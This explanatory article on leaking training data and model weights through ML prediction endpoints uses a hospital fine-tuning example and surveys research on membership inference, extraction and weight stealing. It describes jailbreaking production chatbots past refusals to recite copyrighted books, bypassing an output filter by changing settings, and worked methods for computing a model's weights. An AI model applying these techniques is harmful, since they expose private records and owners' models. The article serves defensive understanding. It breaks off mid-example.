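# Data exfiltration through machine-learning prediction endpoints, and what service perimeters can prevent

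## Prediction endpoints, what they can leak, and who might take it

A prediction endpoint, sometimes called an inference endpoint, is a network address that accepts an input, runs a trained machine-learning model on it and returns the result. A bank's payment system might send each card transaction to one and get back a fraud score. A chatbot's web page sends a question and gets back text. Many organisations rent endpoints from a cloud provider, which supplies the computers, the address and the login checks, while the customer supplies the model and often the private data used to train it.

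Exfiltration means moving data out of the place where its owner means it to stay. This is harder to identify at a prediction endpoint than in a file store, because an endpoint is meant to send out answers. Each answer is computed from the model's weights, the numbers it learned from its training data, so somebody who collects enough answers may learn about the weights or the data. Somebody who obtains the weights and knows the architecture (how those numbers are combined) can run the model without its owner. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the American standards institute NIST (2025) describes the problem as more urgent now that models are entering fields such as medicine, where a leak can expose patients' records.

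### One request, from the ward to the log

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an existing language model on ten years of discharge letters, which means it continues the model's training on this smaller, specialised set of texts. The finished model drafts summaries and proposes diagnosis codes. The hospital runs it on a managed cloud, where the provider operates the serving machines. Details vary by provider, and the steps below follow Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform ("Agent Platform"), the 2026 name for Vertex AI.

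Some copying happens before anyone queries the model. The letters are in a storage bucket in the hospital's own project (a separately governed set of a customer's cloud resources). The training job that reads them runs in a tenant project, which the provider manages outside the customer's own project. Google Cloud's *Managing Tenant Projects* describes a tenant project as dedicated to a single customer. The job writes the model's weights as files, which the hospital keeps in a bucket of its own. When the hospital registers the model for serving, the platform copies those files into another bucket, so two sets now exist. The platform manages this second bucket, and the hospital cannot change its contents, according to Google Cloud's *Custom container requirements for inference*. The letters stay in their original bucket because the model needs its training data only during training.

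When a doctor opens a patient's file and asks for a summary, the hospital's records application is the client that sends the request. It signs in under a service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person, and attaches a bearer token to the request as proof. Anyone who holds the token can use it. If the application uses one service account for everyone, the platform attributes every doctor's requests to the same caller.

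Next, the platform checks the service account's credentials against its identity and access management (IAM) rules, which set which user or program may perform which action on which resource. Here, the account needs permission to request predictions from this endpoint. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* lists separate permissions for requesting predictions, controlling the endpoint and exporting a model. A hospital can therefore let the records application request predictions without letting it download the model. The check covers the caller, the action and the resource, but not the content of the request.

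The request also needs a network route, either over the public internet or through a private endpoint, a network address that the internet cannot reach. A caller on the private route still needs the permission to predict, according to *Architecting and testing Vertex AI prediction endpoints*, a guide on Google's developer forum. A hospital may add a service perimeter, a boundary that denies requests crossing it unless a rule allows them.

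Behind the address the platform forwards the request to a serving container, a package that holds a program and the software it needs to run. Inside is an ordinary web server, which the hospital or a supplier wrote. Google Cloud accepts any programming language and any design, provided the server answers health checks and handles requests in the expected format. When the container starts, its code loads the weights from the platform's bucket into the machine's memory. (A hospital can also pack the weights into the container image, the stored template from which containers start, and then the image registry holds a copy too.)

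The code in the container runs under its own identity. By default, Google Cloud assigns it an account that can read the model files, and warns customers not to rely on that account having any other permissions. The hospital may substitute a service account it created, perhaps because the code needs to consult a table of drug interactions, and the code can then access whatever that account can. The platform also uses service agents, which are accounts that the cloud provider creates and manages so that its services can act on a customer's resources. For example, a service agent fetches the container image from the registry. Service agents are outside the customer's projects, and Google Cloud notes that many of them receive their permissions automatically.

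Then the model runs. It turns the patient's notes into numbers, combines those with the weights layer by layer, and ends with one raw score for each possible output. These raw scores are the logits. To get probabilities, positive numbers that add up to one, the software applies a formula called softmax to the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

If a model choosing among three diagnosis codes gives pneumonia a logit of 4, heart failure 2 and pulmonary embolism 1, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. To generate text, a model repeats this calculation for each next word or word fragment, over a vocabulary of usually tens of thousands of entries.

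How much of this the server returns is a design choice. It might return only the word "pneumonia", the three probabilities, or the logits. A caller who gets only the word learns which score was highest, but one who gets the probabilities can also calculate every difference between logits, because $\ln(p_i/p_j) = z_i - z_j$. Here, $\ln(0.84/0.11)$ recovers the gap of 2 between the pneumonia and heart failure logits, up to rounding. The platform adds a label identifying the deployed model and passes the response to the client, after which no control on the endpoint can recall it.

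Prediction requests leave traces in the logs described in Google Cloud's *Use online inference logging*. Access logs record details such as the time and latency of each request. Container logs capture whatever the serving code prints, which could include a patient's notes after careless debugging. Request-response logging, which is off until the customer enables it, writes a sample of requests and responses, up to all of them, to a database table. A hospital that enables it, for instance to monitor quality, creates a new collection of patient text with its own access rules, and anyone who can read the table can get that text without querying the model.

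### Two assets and three ways out

The hospital has to protect both the training data and the model. NIST makes the same distinction, classing attempts to learn about the training data as data privacy attacks and attempts to learn about the model as model privacy attacks. Leaking the letters in the training data would harm patients, while leaking the model would harm the hospital, or whoever built the underlying model, because it was expensive to develop. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so a thief with the weights may also have fragments of the letters, and can query the model on his own machine for as long as he likes without the queries being logged.

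One way data can leak is through the endpoint's responses. A caller can try to make the model reproduce its training text (training-data extraction) or try to determine from its behaviour whether a given patient's letter was in the training set (membership inference). A caller can also target the model itself, by calculating some of its weights from the responses (parameter extraction) or training another model on them (distillation, which is legitimate with the owner's permission). In all four cases, only the kind of responses the endpoint is meant to give cross the boundary.

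Someone with read access to a bucket, an image registry or a log table can download the contents without using the prediction endpoint. This is ordinary data theft, and ordinary tools apply to it, including audit logs, which Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* describes as records of who did what, where and when.

The remaining way for data to get out is through a serving machine that an attacker controls. That machine holds the weights in memory, handles the doctors' questions, and runs under an account with some permissions. It can send the weights and questions to any address its network lets it reach. The hospital can have trouble finding out which addresses those are. Google Cloud's *Set up connectivity from Agent Platform to other networks* says that customers using one common private-network arrangement often need extensive testing to find out, because they have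 no access to the tenant project.

### Five attackers

The mildest attacker is an authorised caller who sends too many queries. For example, a researcher at a partner clinic might use her valid account to send the endpoint a million queries. She sees the answers and any scores returned with them, which NIST calls query access. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) notes that membership inference requires no special privileges, so the attacker does not seem to be misusing the system. She is therefore hard to distinguish from a legitimate heavy user.

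An outsider with a stolen credential passes the credential check, because the credential is real, and can see exactly what its owner could see. A token from the records application gives access to the model's answers, while one from an administrator's laptop may also give access to the storage buckets.

An insider with access to the model store, such as an engineer who maintains the model, can read the weight files directly without sending a prediction request. Whether the insider can also read the letters depends on how carefully the hospital separated the permissions on its buckets.

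An attacker who hides malicious code in a model package needs no login. When the hospital downloads the model and its serving code from a public site and deploys them, it starts the attacker's program itself. The code can read the weights, the questions, the answers and anything else the container's account can read. NIST classifies malicious code from model suppliers as a supply-chain attack.

An intruder who controls the inference server has broken in from outside, typically through a flaw in the serving software, and sees much the same things as a program planted in advance. Unlike that program, which can do only what its author foresaw, the intruder can look around and adapt, and may get from the container to the machine beneath it. NIST leaves attacks on the hosting platform to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. That division is sensible for a taxonomy, but the hospital has to consider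 these attacks too, because they can also result in the theft of its model's weights.

### Why an endpoint is not a database

The hospital could have put its letters in a database and let staff search them. Each letter would then carry an access list. A cardiology nurse's search would return the cardiology letters, and the psychiatric ones would have no effect on the result.

A model has no letters to withhold. Write $D$ for the set of letters, $A$ for the training procedure and $\theta$ for the weights it produces, so that $\theta = A(D)$. The answer to a question $x$ is then

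$$y = f(x;\theta) = f(x; A(D)).$$

Every answer depends on the whole of $D$, even when the question is innocent. A database that returns averages has a milder form of the same problem. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore et al., 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, describes the result as a model that "flattens internal data silos". Its example is Bob, an employee outside the personnel department who gets access to a model fine-tuned on personnel files. He may never see a file word for word, but while drafting an ordinary email he can receive a paraphrase of a confidential policy without trying to extract anything.

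Some information need not be much. If the model would have given the same answer without Mrs Smith's letter in the training set, that answer reveals nothing about her letter. Differential privacy turns this thought into a guarantee. For any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results, a training procedure must satisfy

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S].$$

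A small $\varepsilon$ means that one record can hardly affect the result. Bhatt and colleagues object that a useful model often needs a large $\varepsilon$, and that the usual guarantee covers single records while secrets tend to be spread over many. For $k$ records the factor grows to $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so with $\varepsilon = 1$ the bound is about 2.7 for a patient with one letter, but for a patient with forty it is roughly $2 \times 10^{17}$, which is effectively no protection. A hospital could treat all of a patient's letters as one record, but the model would be less accurate.

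Restoring the access list after training is difficult. One option is to keep psychiatric knowledge in its own part of the network, but *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from general ability without degrading the model. Another is to tell the model who is asking and rely on it to refuse. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4.1, now an old model, struggled with several interacting access rules. Its successors may well do better, but a model that interprets a rule for itself still follows it only with some probability. Output filters can look for patterns such as names and identity numbers, but as Bhatt and colleagues point out, they cannot determine whether an answer derives from documents that the user may not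 read.

Bhatt and colleagues' own remedy is to decide before training who may use the model. Users must be allowed to read every document it is trained on. This prevents leaks of documents to colleagues, since the model can reveal nothing from them that the user could not have looked up. But training on more documents can leave fewer permitted users. A model for the whole staff could learn only from letters that all staff may read, and a hospital has almost none of those, while a model trained on all the letters might have no permitted users. Bhatt and colleagues therefore look for groups of people who share access to many documents, and a Microsoft product uses a version of the method. It would suit a cardiology department with its own letters. The rule protects only the letters, though. A cardiologist may be allowed to read every letter but have no right to the model's weights, and the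 rule does not limit what she can work out about the weights from the model's answers.

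## Recovering training data from a model's answers

An endpoint can reveal the hospital's letters only if the model behind it has memorised something about them. During training, a program adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or part of one) in each training text. Much of what the model learns is general, such as the usual order of a discharge letter. But the same adjustments also raise the probability of the particular sentence about Mrs Smith's fall, and some of that increase can remain when training ends. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes memorisation broadly, counting a text as memorised if somebody can tell from the model itself that it trained on that text. Models memorise some of their training data, but far from all of it.

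Training-data extraction gives an attacker the text itself, while membership inference only tells him whether a record he already has, or can guess closely, was in the training set. Even so, if a model's training set came entirely from an HIV clinic, knowing that a man's letter was in it reveals his diagnosis.

### Membership inference

The attacker needs a score that tends to differ between records the model trained on and records it did not. The usual choice is the loss, which is low when the model gives the record's tokens high probabilities. For a record $x$ of $T$ tokens,

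$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A low loss alone proves little, because a paragraph of standard consent wording has a low loss in any competent model. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for this. The attacker trains many reference models of the same design on random subsets of similar data, so that some of them have seen the record and others have not. He measures the record's loss under each and gets two distributions. Then he takes the loss $s$ under the hospital's model and compares how probable it is in each:

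$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(s \mid x \text{ in training set})}{p(s \mid x \text{ not in training set})}.$$

A high ratio suggests that the record was a member, so the attacker picks a threshold and flags every record whose ratio exceeds it. The true-positive rate is the share of members flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members flagged.

Average accuracy is a poor summary of such an attack. For example, an attack tested on 1,000 letters from the training set and 1,000 others might flag 600 of the members and 400 of the non-members. It would be right 60% of the time, but two in five of its flags would be wrong, so no single flag would be reliable. Another attack might identify ten members without error and guess at random on the other 1,990 letters. Its accuracy would be about 50.25%, barely better than chance, but it would expose ten patients with certainty. Researchers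 therefore report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, often 1%.

Even strong membership inference attacks do poorly against large language models trained in the ordinary way. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member; guessing gives 0.5. When the models passed over their data once, as is common in large training runs, LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Some earlier papers reported about 0.8 with attacks that needed less computation, but their non-members were texts written after the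 model's training cutoff, so an attack could succeed by detecting a text's date.

Membership is much easier to infer when a model is trained on the same text repeatedly. Hayes and colleagues trained one small model for one pass over a full dataset and another of the same design for two passes over half of it, so both processed the same amount of text. The AUC was 0.620 with one pass and 0.744 with two. Fine-tuning often involves several passes over a small dataset, so the hospital's model is more exposed. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that uses the tokens a fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. Even at those tokens, the model tends to give the correct token a raised probability if the text was in its training data. With GPT-2 fine-tuned on the WikiText dataset, the attack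 found 66.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, against 17.5% for the best earlier method. It needed no model training, only two model passes per record. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so the exact figure may not hold for modern models.

The attacker's flags are less reliable when members are rare. Suppose he has 10,000 candidate letters, of which only 100 were in the training set. If he flags 66% of members and 1% of non-members, he flags 66 members and 99 non-members, so a flag is right 40% of the time. If half the candidates had been members, it would have been right more than 98% of the time. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) accounts for the rarity of members and finds that LiRA's precision falls well below the near-perfect values of earlier tests. It also finds that the records LiRA picks out as most vulnerable change from run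 to run. Standard measures against overfitting and starting from an existing model each removed much of the attack's advantage without making the models less useful. The hospital does start from an existing model, but so did Ilić and colleagues, so fine-tuning is no protection by itself. Much depends on how hard the hospital trains on its own letters.

### The prefix and suffix test

The standard test for extraction uses a 100-token passage that the researcher knows was in the training data. The researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix, about 38 words) and checks whether it returns the other 50 (the suffix) word for word.

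An exact match of that length is improbable in one attempt even when the model has learned the passage well. If $q_t$ is the probability of the correct token at position $t$, one random sample reproduces the suffix with probability

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{50} q_t.$$

With every $q_t$ at 0.9, $p$ is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005. But an attacker can ask again, and the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

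$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, an attacker has about a 40% chance of extracting a 50-token passage at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99.4% chance in 1,000. A 500-token letter with the same probability per token has a chance of roughly $10^{-23}$ of appearing in any one sample, so extracting it whole by repeated sampling is impractical. But an attacker who could recognise each correct piece could collect the letter 50 tokens at a time, in about 2,000 queries.

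All this assumes that the server picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely token, so repeating a query returns the same answer. In the example above, greedy decoding would return the suffix on the first query, since a token with probability 0.9 is always the most likely. But if the correct token is only the second most likely at even one position, greedy decoding never produces the passage.

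The test gives the attacker real training text, so it measures what someone could extract in favourable conditions. Attacks without such text give a lower figure, and they miss any extractable text they happen not to trigger.

### ChatGPT in 2023

The standard test, which prompts a model with a true prefix, was ineffective on ChatGPT because chatbots are trained further to hold a conversation and don't usually complete a sentence the user has begun. In the best-known extraction, described in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr and colleagues (2023) instead told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It did so several hundred times and then drifted into other text. Most of that text was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied directly from training data. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), the method made ChatGPT emit training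 data 150 times as often as in normal use.

Nasr and colleagues did not have OpenAI's training set, so they counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text in a large collection of typical training data. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters. The attack worked on an early version of ChatGPT but no longer does. It showed that conversational training can hide memorised text without removing it.

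### Whole books from production models

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract much longer texts. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 through the providers' ordinary interfaces, without access to logits or probabilities. They chose thirteen books, mostly because earlier work had found that an open model had memorised them heavily. Eleven of the books were in copyright in the United States. As a control, they added a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training.

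In the first phase, the researchers gave a model the opening words of a book and told it to continue the original. They went on only if the answer reproduced at least 60% of the next stretch of the book in one unbroken run of words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its refusals, on them. A program made small random changes to the instruction and sent up to 10,000 variants, one after another, until one worked.

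In the second phase, they repeatedly asked the model to continue without giving it any more of the book. The loop ended when the model returned a refusal or a message that the story had ended, or when the query budget ran out. A server error could also end it early.

To measure the result, Ahmed and colleagues looked for runs of words that appeared in both the book and the output, in the same order. They joined runs separated by no more than two words and discarded any shorter than 20 words. Then they joined the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discarded everything shorter than 100. Near-verbatim recall is the number of matching words left, $m$, divided by the number of words in the book:

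$$\text{recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}.$$

The measure does not count paraphrases or correct passages in the wrong place, so it tends to underestimate how much text was recovered. The 100-word minimum makes coincidental matches very unlikely, which matters because the providers do not disclose their training data. The control novel did not get past the first phase.

These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers the second phase only.

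| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These figures don't rank the models by how much they memorise, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly report the best single run. GPT-4.1's figure is low because of a refusal at the end of the first chapter. They recovered more of the text when they restarted at each chapter and retried refused requests, which sometimes worked. The Harry Potter results aren't typical either. Although Claude 3.7 Sonnet also returned more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, most experiments on the copyrighted books recovered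 10% or less, and the first phase failed on every model for one book. A low percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 returned 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which is about 3,700 words.

The researchers notified the providers in September 2025 and waited 90 days, after which the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Later models may well behave differently. At $120 a copy, the procedure is too expensive for pirating novels, but $120 would be a low price for a hospital's letters, which are not sold.

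### Why a membership guarantee does not settle extraction

Recall measures how much one procedure extracted from a model, but an owner deciding whether to open an endpoint would rather know how many queries the best attack would need. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) defines the risk in those terms. The attacker is an ordinary caller who can choose prompts and see the text returned. The service may also return the probabilities of the top few tokens and let the attacker adjust how it picks among them, but the attacker cannot see the weights or the training process. Extraction occurs when some prompt makes the service emit text from a set the owner wants to protect, which may include near matches as well as exact passages. A service is $(l,b)$-inextractable if the attacker needs at least $2^b$ queries on average to obtain any protected passage of $l$ tokens.

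To estimate $b$, Liu and colleagues assume the worst: the attacker already has the whole text and only wants to make the service produce the end of it. At each position they find the rank $r_t$ of the correct token among all the tokens the model might produce. However he adjusts the sampling, the tokens ranked above the correct one stay at least as likely as it is, so its probability cannot exceed $1/r_t$. For the whole passage,

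$$p \le \prod_{t=1}^{l} \frac{1}{r_t}.$$

If a phone number takes ten tokens, with eight ranked first and two ranked second, the bound is 1/4, so $b$ is 2 and four queries might be enough. A real attacker could not tune the sampling this well without knowing the ranks, and so will usually need more queries.

Owners more often judge this risk by indistinguishability, which means that nobody can tell a model trained with a given record from one trained without it. Weak results in membership inference are evidence for it. Differential privacy guarantees it to the degree that $\varepsilon$ sets, in practice with a small added allowance $\delta$. For membership inference this means a ceiling,

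$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, an attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate can identify at most 2.7% of the training set's members. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the upper bound is nearly 3,000 times the false-positive rate, which exceeds 100% in this case and so doesn't limit the attacker.

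Liu and colleagues prove that a tight differential privacy guarantee does not make extraction hard. Let $p_0$ be the probability that a model trained without a record emits a certain passage, and $p_1$ the probability after training on it. Differential privacy limits the ratio $p_1/p_0$, but an extraction attempt succeeds with probability $p_1$. Suppose $p_0$ is already 0.5, perhaps because the passage is famous and appears in other records. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the record's membership is almost undetectable, yet the model still emits the passage about half the time. Conversely, if training raises the probability from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-6}$, the millionfold increase reveals membership, but the attacker would need about a million queries to see the passage once.

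Experiments support the separation. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between a record's exposure to LiRA and to extraction. In a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron, Liu and colleagues found a stronger link when they judged membership by raw loss than when they corrected the loss for how predictable the text was anyway. That fits their argument, because raw loss, like extraction, depends on $p_1$ alone.

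How much this matters depends on what the owner wants to protect. A publisher cares whether the model prints a chapter, whatever the reason. For Mrs Smith, all that matters is what her own letter added, so the ratio is close to the right measure of her privacy.

### Private records in a fine-tuned model

Books are good targets for an attacker because copies appear in several common training collections, anyone can look up the opening line, and the output can be checked against the original. A discharge letter may appear in the training set only once, and the attacker has no original to check the output against. But the attacker may need only a date of birth or an address, which is a few tokens long, and short strings are much easier to extract.

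Furukawa and Oprea (2026) study this case in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. They inserted invented personal details into medical and legal question-and-answer data and fine-tuned models on it. The attacker knows a person's name and wants that person's email address, city or date of birth. In some versions of the attack, he also has a few keywords about the case, a summary of at most two sentences, or the whole record with the personal details blacked out. He can see token probabilities but not the model's weights.

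A model's most probable answer may simply be a common one, so an attacker learns more by comparing its probabilities with and without the target's details. For example, an attacker who wants a patient's city might find that, after a prompt describing the patient, the model gives London a probability of 0.30 and Hull 0.05. After a neutral prompt that names no patient, it gives London 0.28 and Hull 0.002. The patient's details barely change the probability of London but raise that of Hull 25-fold, which suggests that the model associates this patient with Hull. Furukawa and Oprea's method searches widely for plausible complete answers and then re-ranks them by this kind of comparison. It recovered more details than the usual search methods. Even a little knowledge of the person's circumstances, which a colleague or relative would often have, could make the attack substantially more successful.

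*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) reports recovery rates on real correspondence. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned several models on 10,000 Enron emails, then tried to recover the email addresses and phone numbers. Llama 2 7B reproduced 35.9% of the email addresses when given the text before each one. When they took 16 samples and used the text after the address to choose among them, the figure rose to about 50%. They also tested diffusion language models, which can fill a gap using the words on both sides. These suit an attacker who has a redacted copy of the records, for instance from a court-ordered release. One of them, LLaDA, recovered 1.4% of the missing email addresses before fine-tuning and 40.5% afterwards.

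Longer passages were much harder to recover. On a different dataset of the same size, the fully fine-tuned LLaDA was given half the tokens of each 100-token passage and reproduced fewer than 0.5% of the passages verbatim. Multiplying token probabilities predicts roughly this gap.

These rates are probably higher than a carefully trained hospital model would show, since Wang and Asokan made five passes over the data to ensure there was some memorisation to measure. Enron's emails have also been public for years, and Furukawa and Oprea point out that a model's original training may have included such text, in which case fine-tuning may only make already memorised text easier to extract. LLaDA's rate of 1.4% before fine-tuning makes that less likely to be the full explanation. Further training on general instructions reduced the recovery of email addresses from LLaDA but barely changed the recovery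 of phone numbers.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines models trained on data where personal details appear only in the inputs and never in the answers, as when a model reads a patient's letter and returns a diagnosis code. Such models can still memorise the details, and an attacker who has the words that came just before a detail in the record can test whether the model has memorised it.

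### Defences

Deduplication means removing repeated texts before training, so that the model does not train on them repeatedly. It suits web collections, where one article may appear on many sites, and Hayes and colleagues' comparison of one training pass with two suggests why it should help. It does less for the hospital, where most letters are already unique. It can remove the letterheads and standard paragraphs, but those are not the secrets. Liu and colleagues warn that careless deduplication could increase the worst-case risk, because stripping out near-duplicates leaves the remaining texts more distinctive, and the easily extracted passages in their tests included distinctive ones as well as boilerplate. They infer this from the kinds of text that leaked and did not test deduplication itself.

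An output filter compares each answer with protected text and blocks a match. Ahmed and colleagues encountered one on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which after a number of turns began to return empty responses with a link to a notice about reciting copyrighted material. They got past the filters by changing settings, including the length of each answer. A filter that checks each answer separately will have trouble detecting a book extracted in hundreds of short pieces. Private records pose a further problem because the filter needs a list of what to block. If a hospital listed every patient's phone number, the filter would also block a number when a doctor legitimately asked for it, unless it could identify who was asking. A list of strings would also miss a diagnosis expressed in different words.

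Hiding a model's output probabilities withholds information that several attacks need. LiRA needs the loss on a given record, and Furukawa and Oprea's method needs the likelihood of each candidate answer. Hiding probabilities also makes a model's weights harder to calculate. Liu and colleagues list GPT-5 and Claude as returning no probabilities, Azure's OpenAI service as returning the top five, and GPT-4 and Gemini as returning the top twenty. Even without probabilities, Ahmed and colleagues extracted whole books. A caller can also estimate a probability by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, though this is slow and fails for rare ones.

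Limiting the probabilities that an endpoint returns is more effective when combined with training that discourages recitation. Liu and colleagues measured the share of passages from a collection of books that their worst-case attacker could extract from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 within $2^{32}$ queries. The share fell from 20% for the original model to 0.4% after instruction training and ParaPO, a method that trains a model to prefer other wording to a verbatim copy. Restricting the returned probabilities as well reduced it to 0.03%. The test covered only passages from books, and a model that has learned to avoid long quotations can still reveal a short detail such as a date of birth.

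Only differential privacy comes with a proof, and it fits the hospital's problem best, since an attack like Furukawa and Oprea's depends on the difference that one person's record made. The usual method changes each step of training. For every record in a batch of $B$, the program computes the gradient $g_i$, which is the adjustment to the weights that this record calls for. It scales down any gradient longer than a limit $C$, adds the gradients together and mixes in random noise:

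$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathrm{clip}(g_i, C) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

Clipping limits how much any one letter can change the weights, and the noise masks the influence that remains. A larger $\sigma$ gives a smaller $\varepsilon$.

Both steps reduce accuracy. The noise in the average has size $\sigma C/B$, so it is a hundred times smaller with a batch of 1,000 letters than with a batch of ten. A small department with few letters therefore gets a worse model for the same protection. Some of the loss is unavoidable with any method. If only one letter in ten years describes a certain drug reaction, the model cannot learn about the reaction from that letter, because a single letter can barely influence the model. The hospital can raise $\varepsilon$ to recover accuracy, but the upper bound on membership inference rises exponentially with $\varepsilon$.

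A small $\varepsilon$ can also reduce extraction less than hoped. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails with differential privacy, extraction fell, but lowering $\varepsilon$ further did not reduce it by several orders of magnitude. The shortfall was clearest for ten-token strings, which are about the length of a phone number.

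## Computing a model's weights from its answers

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one letter, but it does not hide the model's weights. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes an extreme case in which training ignores the data and sets every weight to zero. This training is perfectly private, but a caller could still calculate the weights from the model's answers.

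The calculation is simplest for logistic regression, a small kind of model that makes yes-or-no predictions. Suppose the hospital also has one that estimates the probability $p$ that a discharged patient will return within a month. The model multiplies each of $d$ measurements by a weight, adds a constant $b$ called the bias, and converts the total to a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}.$$

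A caller can reverse the conversion. The odds are $p/(1-p)$, and their logarithm is the total itself:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b.$$

The attacker knows both the chosen input $x$ and the returned $p$, so each answer gives a linear equation in which only the $d$ weights and the bias are unknown. After $d+1$ queries, the attacker has as many equations as unknowns and can solve for all of them, as long as no equation follows from the others.

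For example, let the model have two measurements, with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.5$. The attacker sends three inputs:

| Input | Answer | Log-odds | What the log-odds equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.50 | $b$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.50 | $w_1 + b$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.50 | $w_2 + b$ |

Subtracting the top row from the other two gives weights of 2.00 and −1.00.

Rounding the answers gives very little protection. With two decimals the endpoint returns 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and the same subtraction gives weights of about (1.95, −0.98) and a bias of 0.49. The copy's decisions match the original's even more closely than its weights do. The original predicts a return when $x_2 < 2x_1 + 0.5$, and the copy when $x_2 < 1.99x_1 + 0.5$. Rounding causes larger errors near 0 and 1, where a change of 0.005 in the probability changes the log-odds a lot, but the attacker can choose inputs that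 keep the answers near 0.5. The attacker can also send extra queries so that the errors partly cancel. When Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that saw only the predicted class.

On the paper's two-class test models, extraction took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time. The number of queries needed doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so an attacker would still need only $d+1$ answers to extract a hospital's model fitted to a million patients.

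If the endpoint returns only "yes" or "no", the attacker has to search for inputs where the answer flips, because $w\cdot x+b$ is close to zero there. Finding each such point takes a series of queries, and the average number of queries rose to about 2,050. The attacker still learns the weights only up to a common factor, since doubling the weights and the bias leaves every answer unchanged.

A neural network's weights are harder to compute because the equations aren't linear. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknowns by searching for weights that reproduced the answers they had collected. With 1,112 queries, their copy agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs, and with 11,125 it agreed on 99.96%. Such a search can find weights that fit the answers well but differ from the original ones.

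Stolen weights can also make it easier to reconstruct training data. In another test, Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries, then used the copy to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in the original model's training set. Attacking the endpoint directly would have taken about twenty times as many queries.

### The last layer of a language model

Large language models have billions of weights, and their inputs are tokens, which an attacker cannot change by tiny amounts. Earlier methods for neural networks relied on measuring how such changes affected the output, and they worked forward from the input. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that starts from the output instead.

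The layers of a language model turn a prompt $p$ into a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden state $g(p)$. The number $h$ is the model's hidden width. The last layer is a matrix $W$ with one row for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary, and it converts the hidden state into logits:

$$z = W\,g(p).$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. One version of Meta's LLaMA has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so it produces 32,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers. Most of the logits must therefore be predictable from the others.

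A tiny model shows how an attacker can use this. Suppose it has three tokens and a width of two, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

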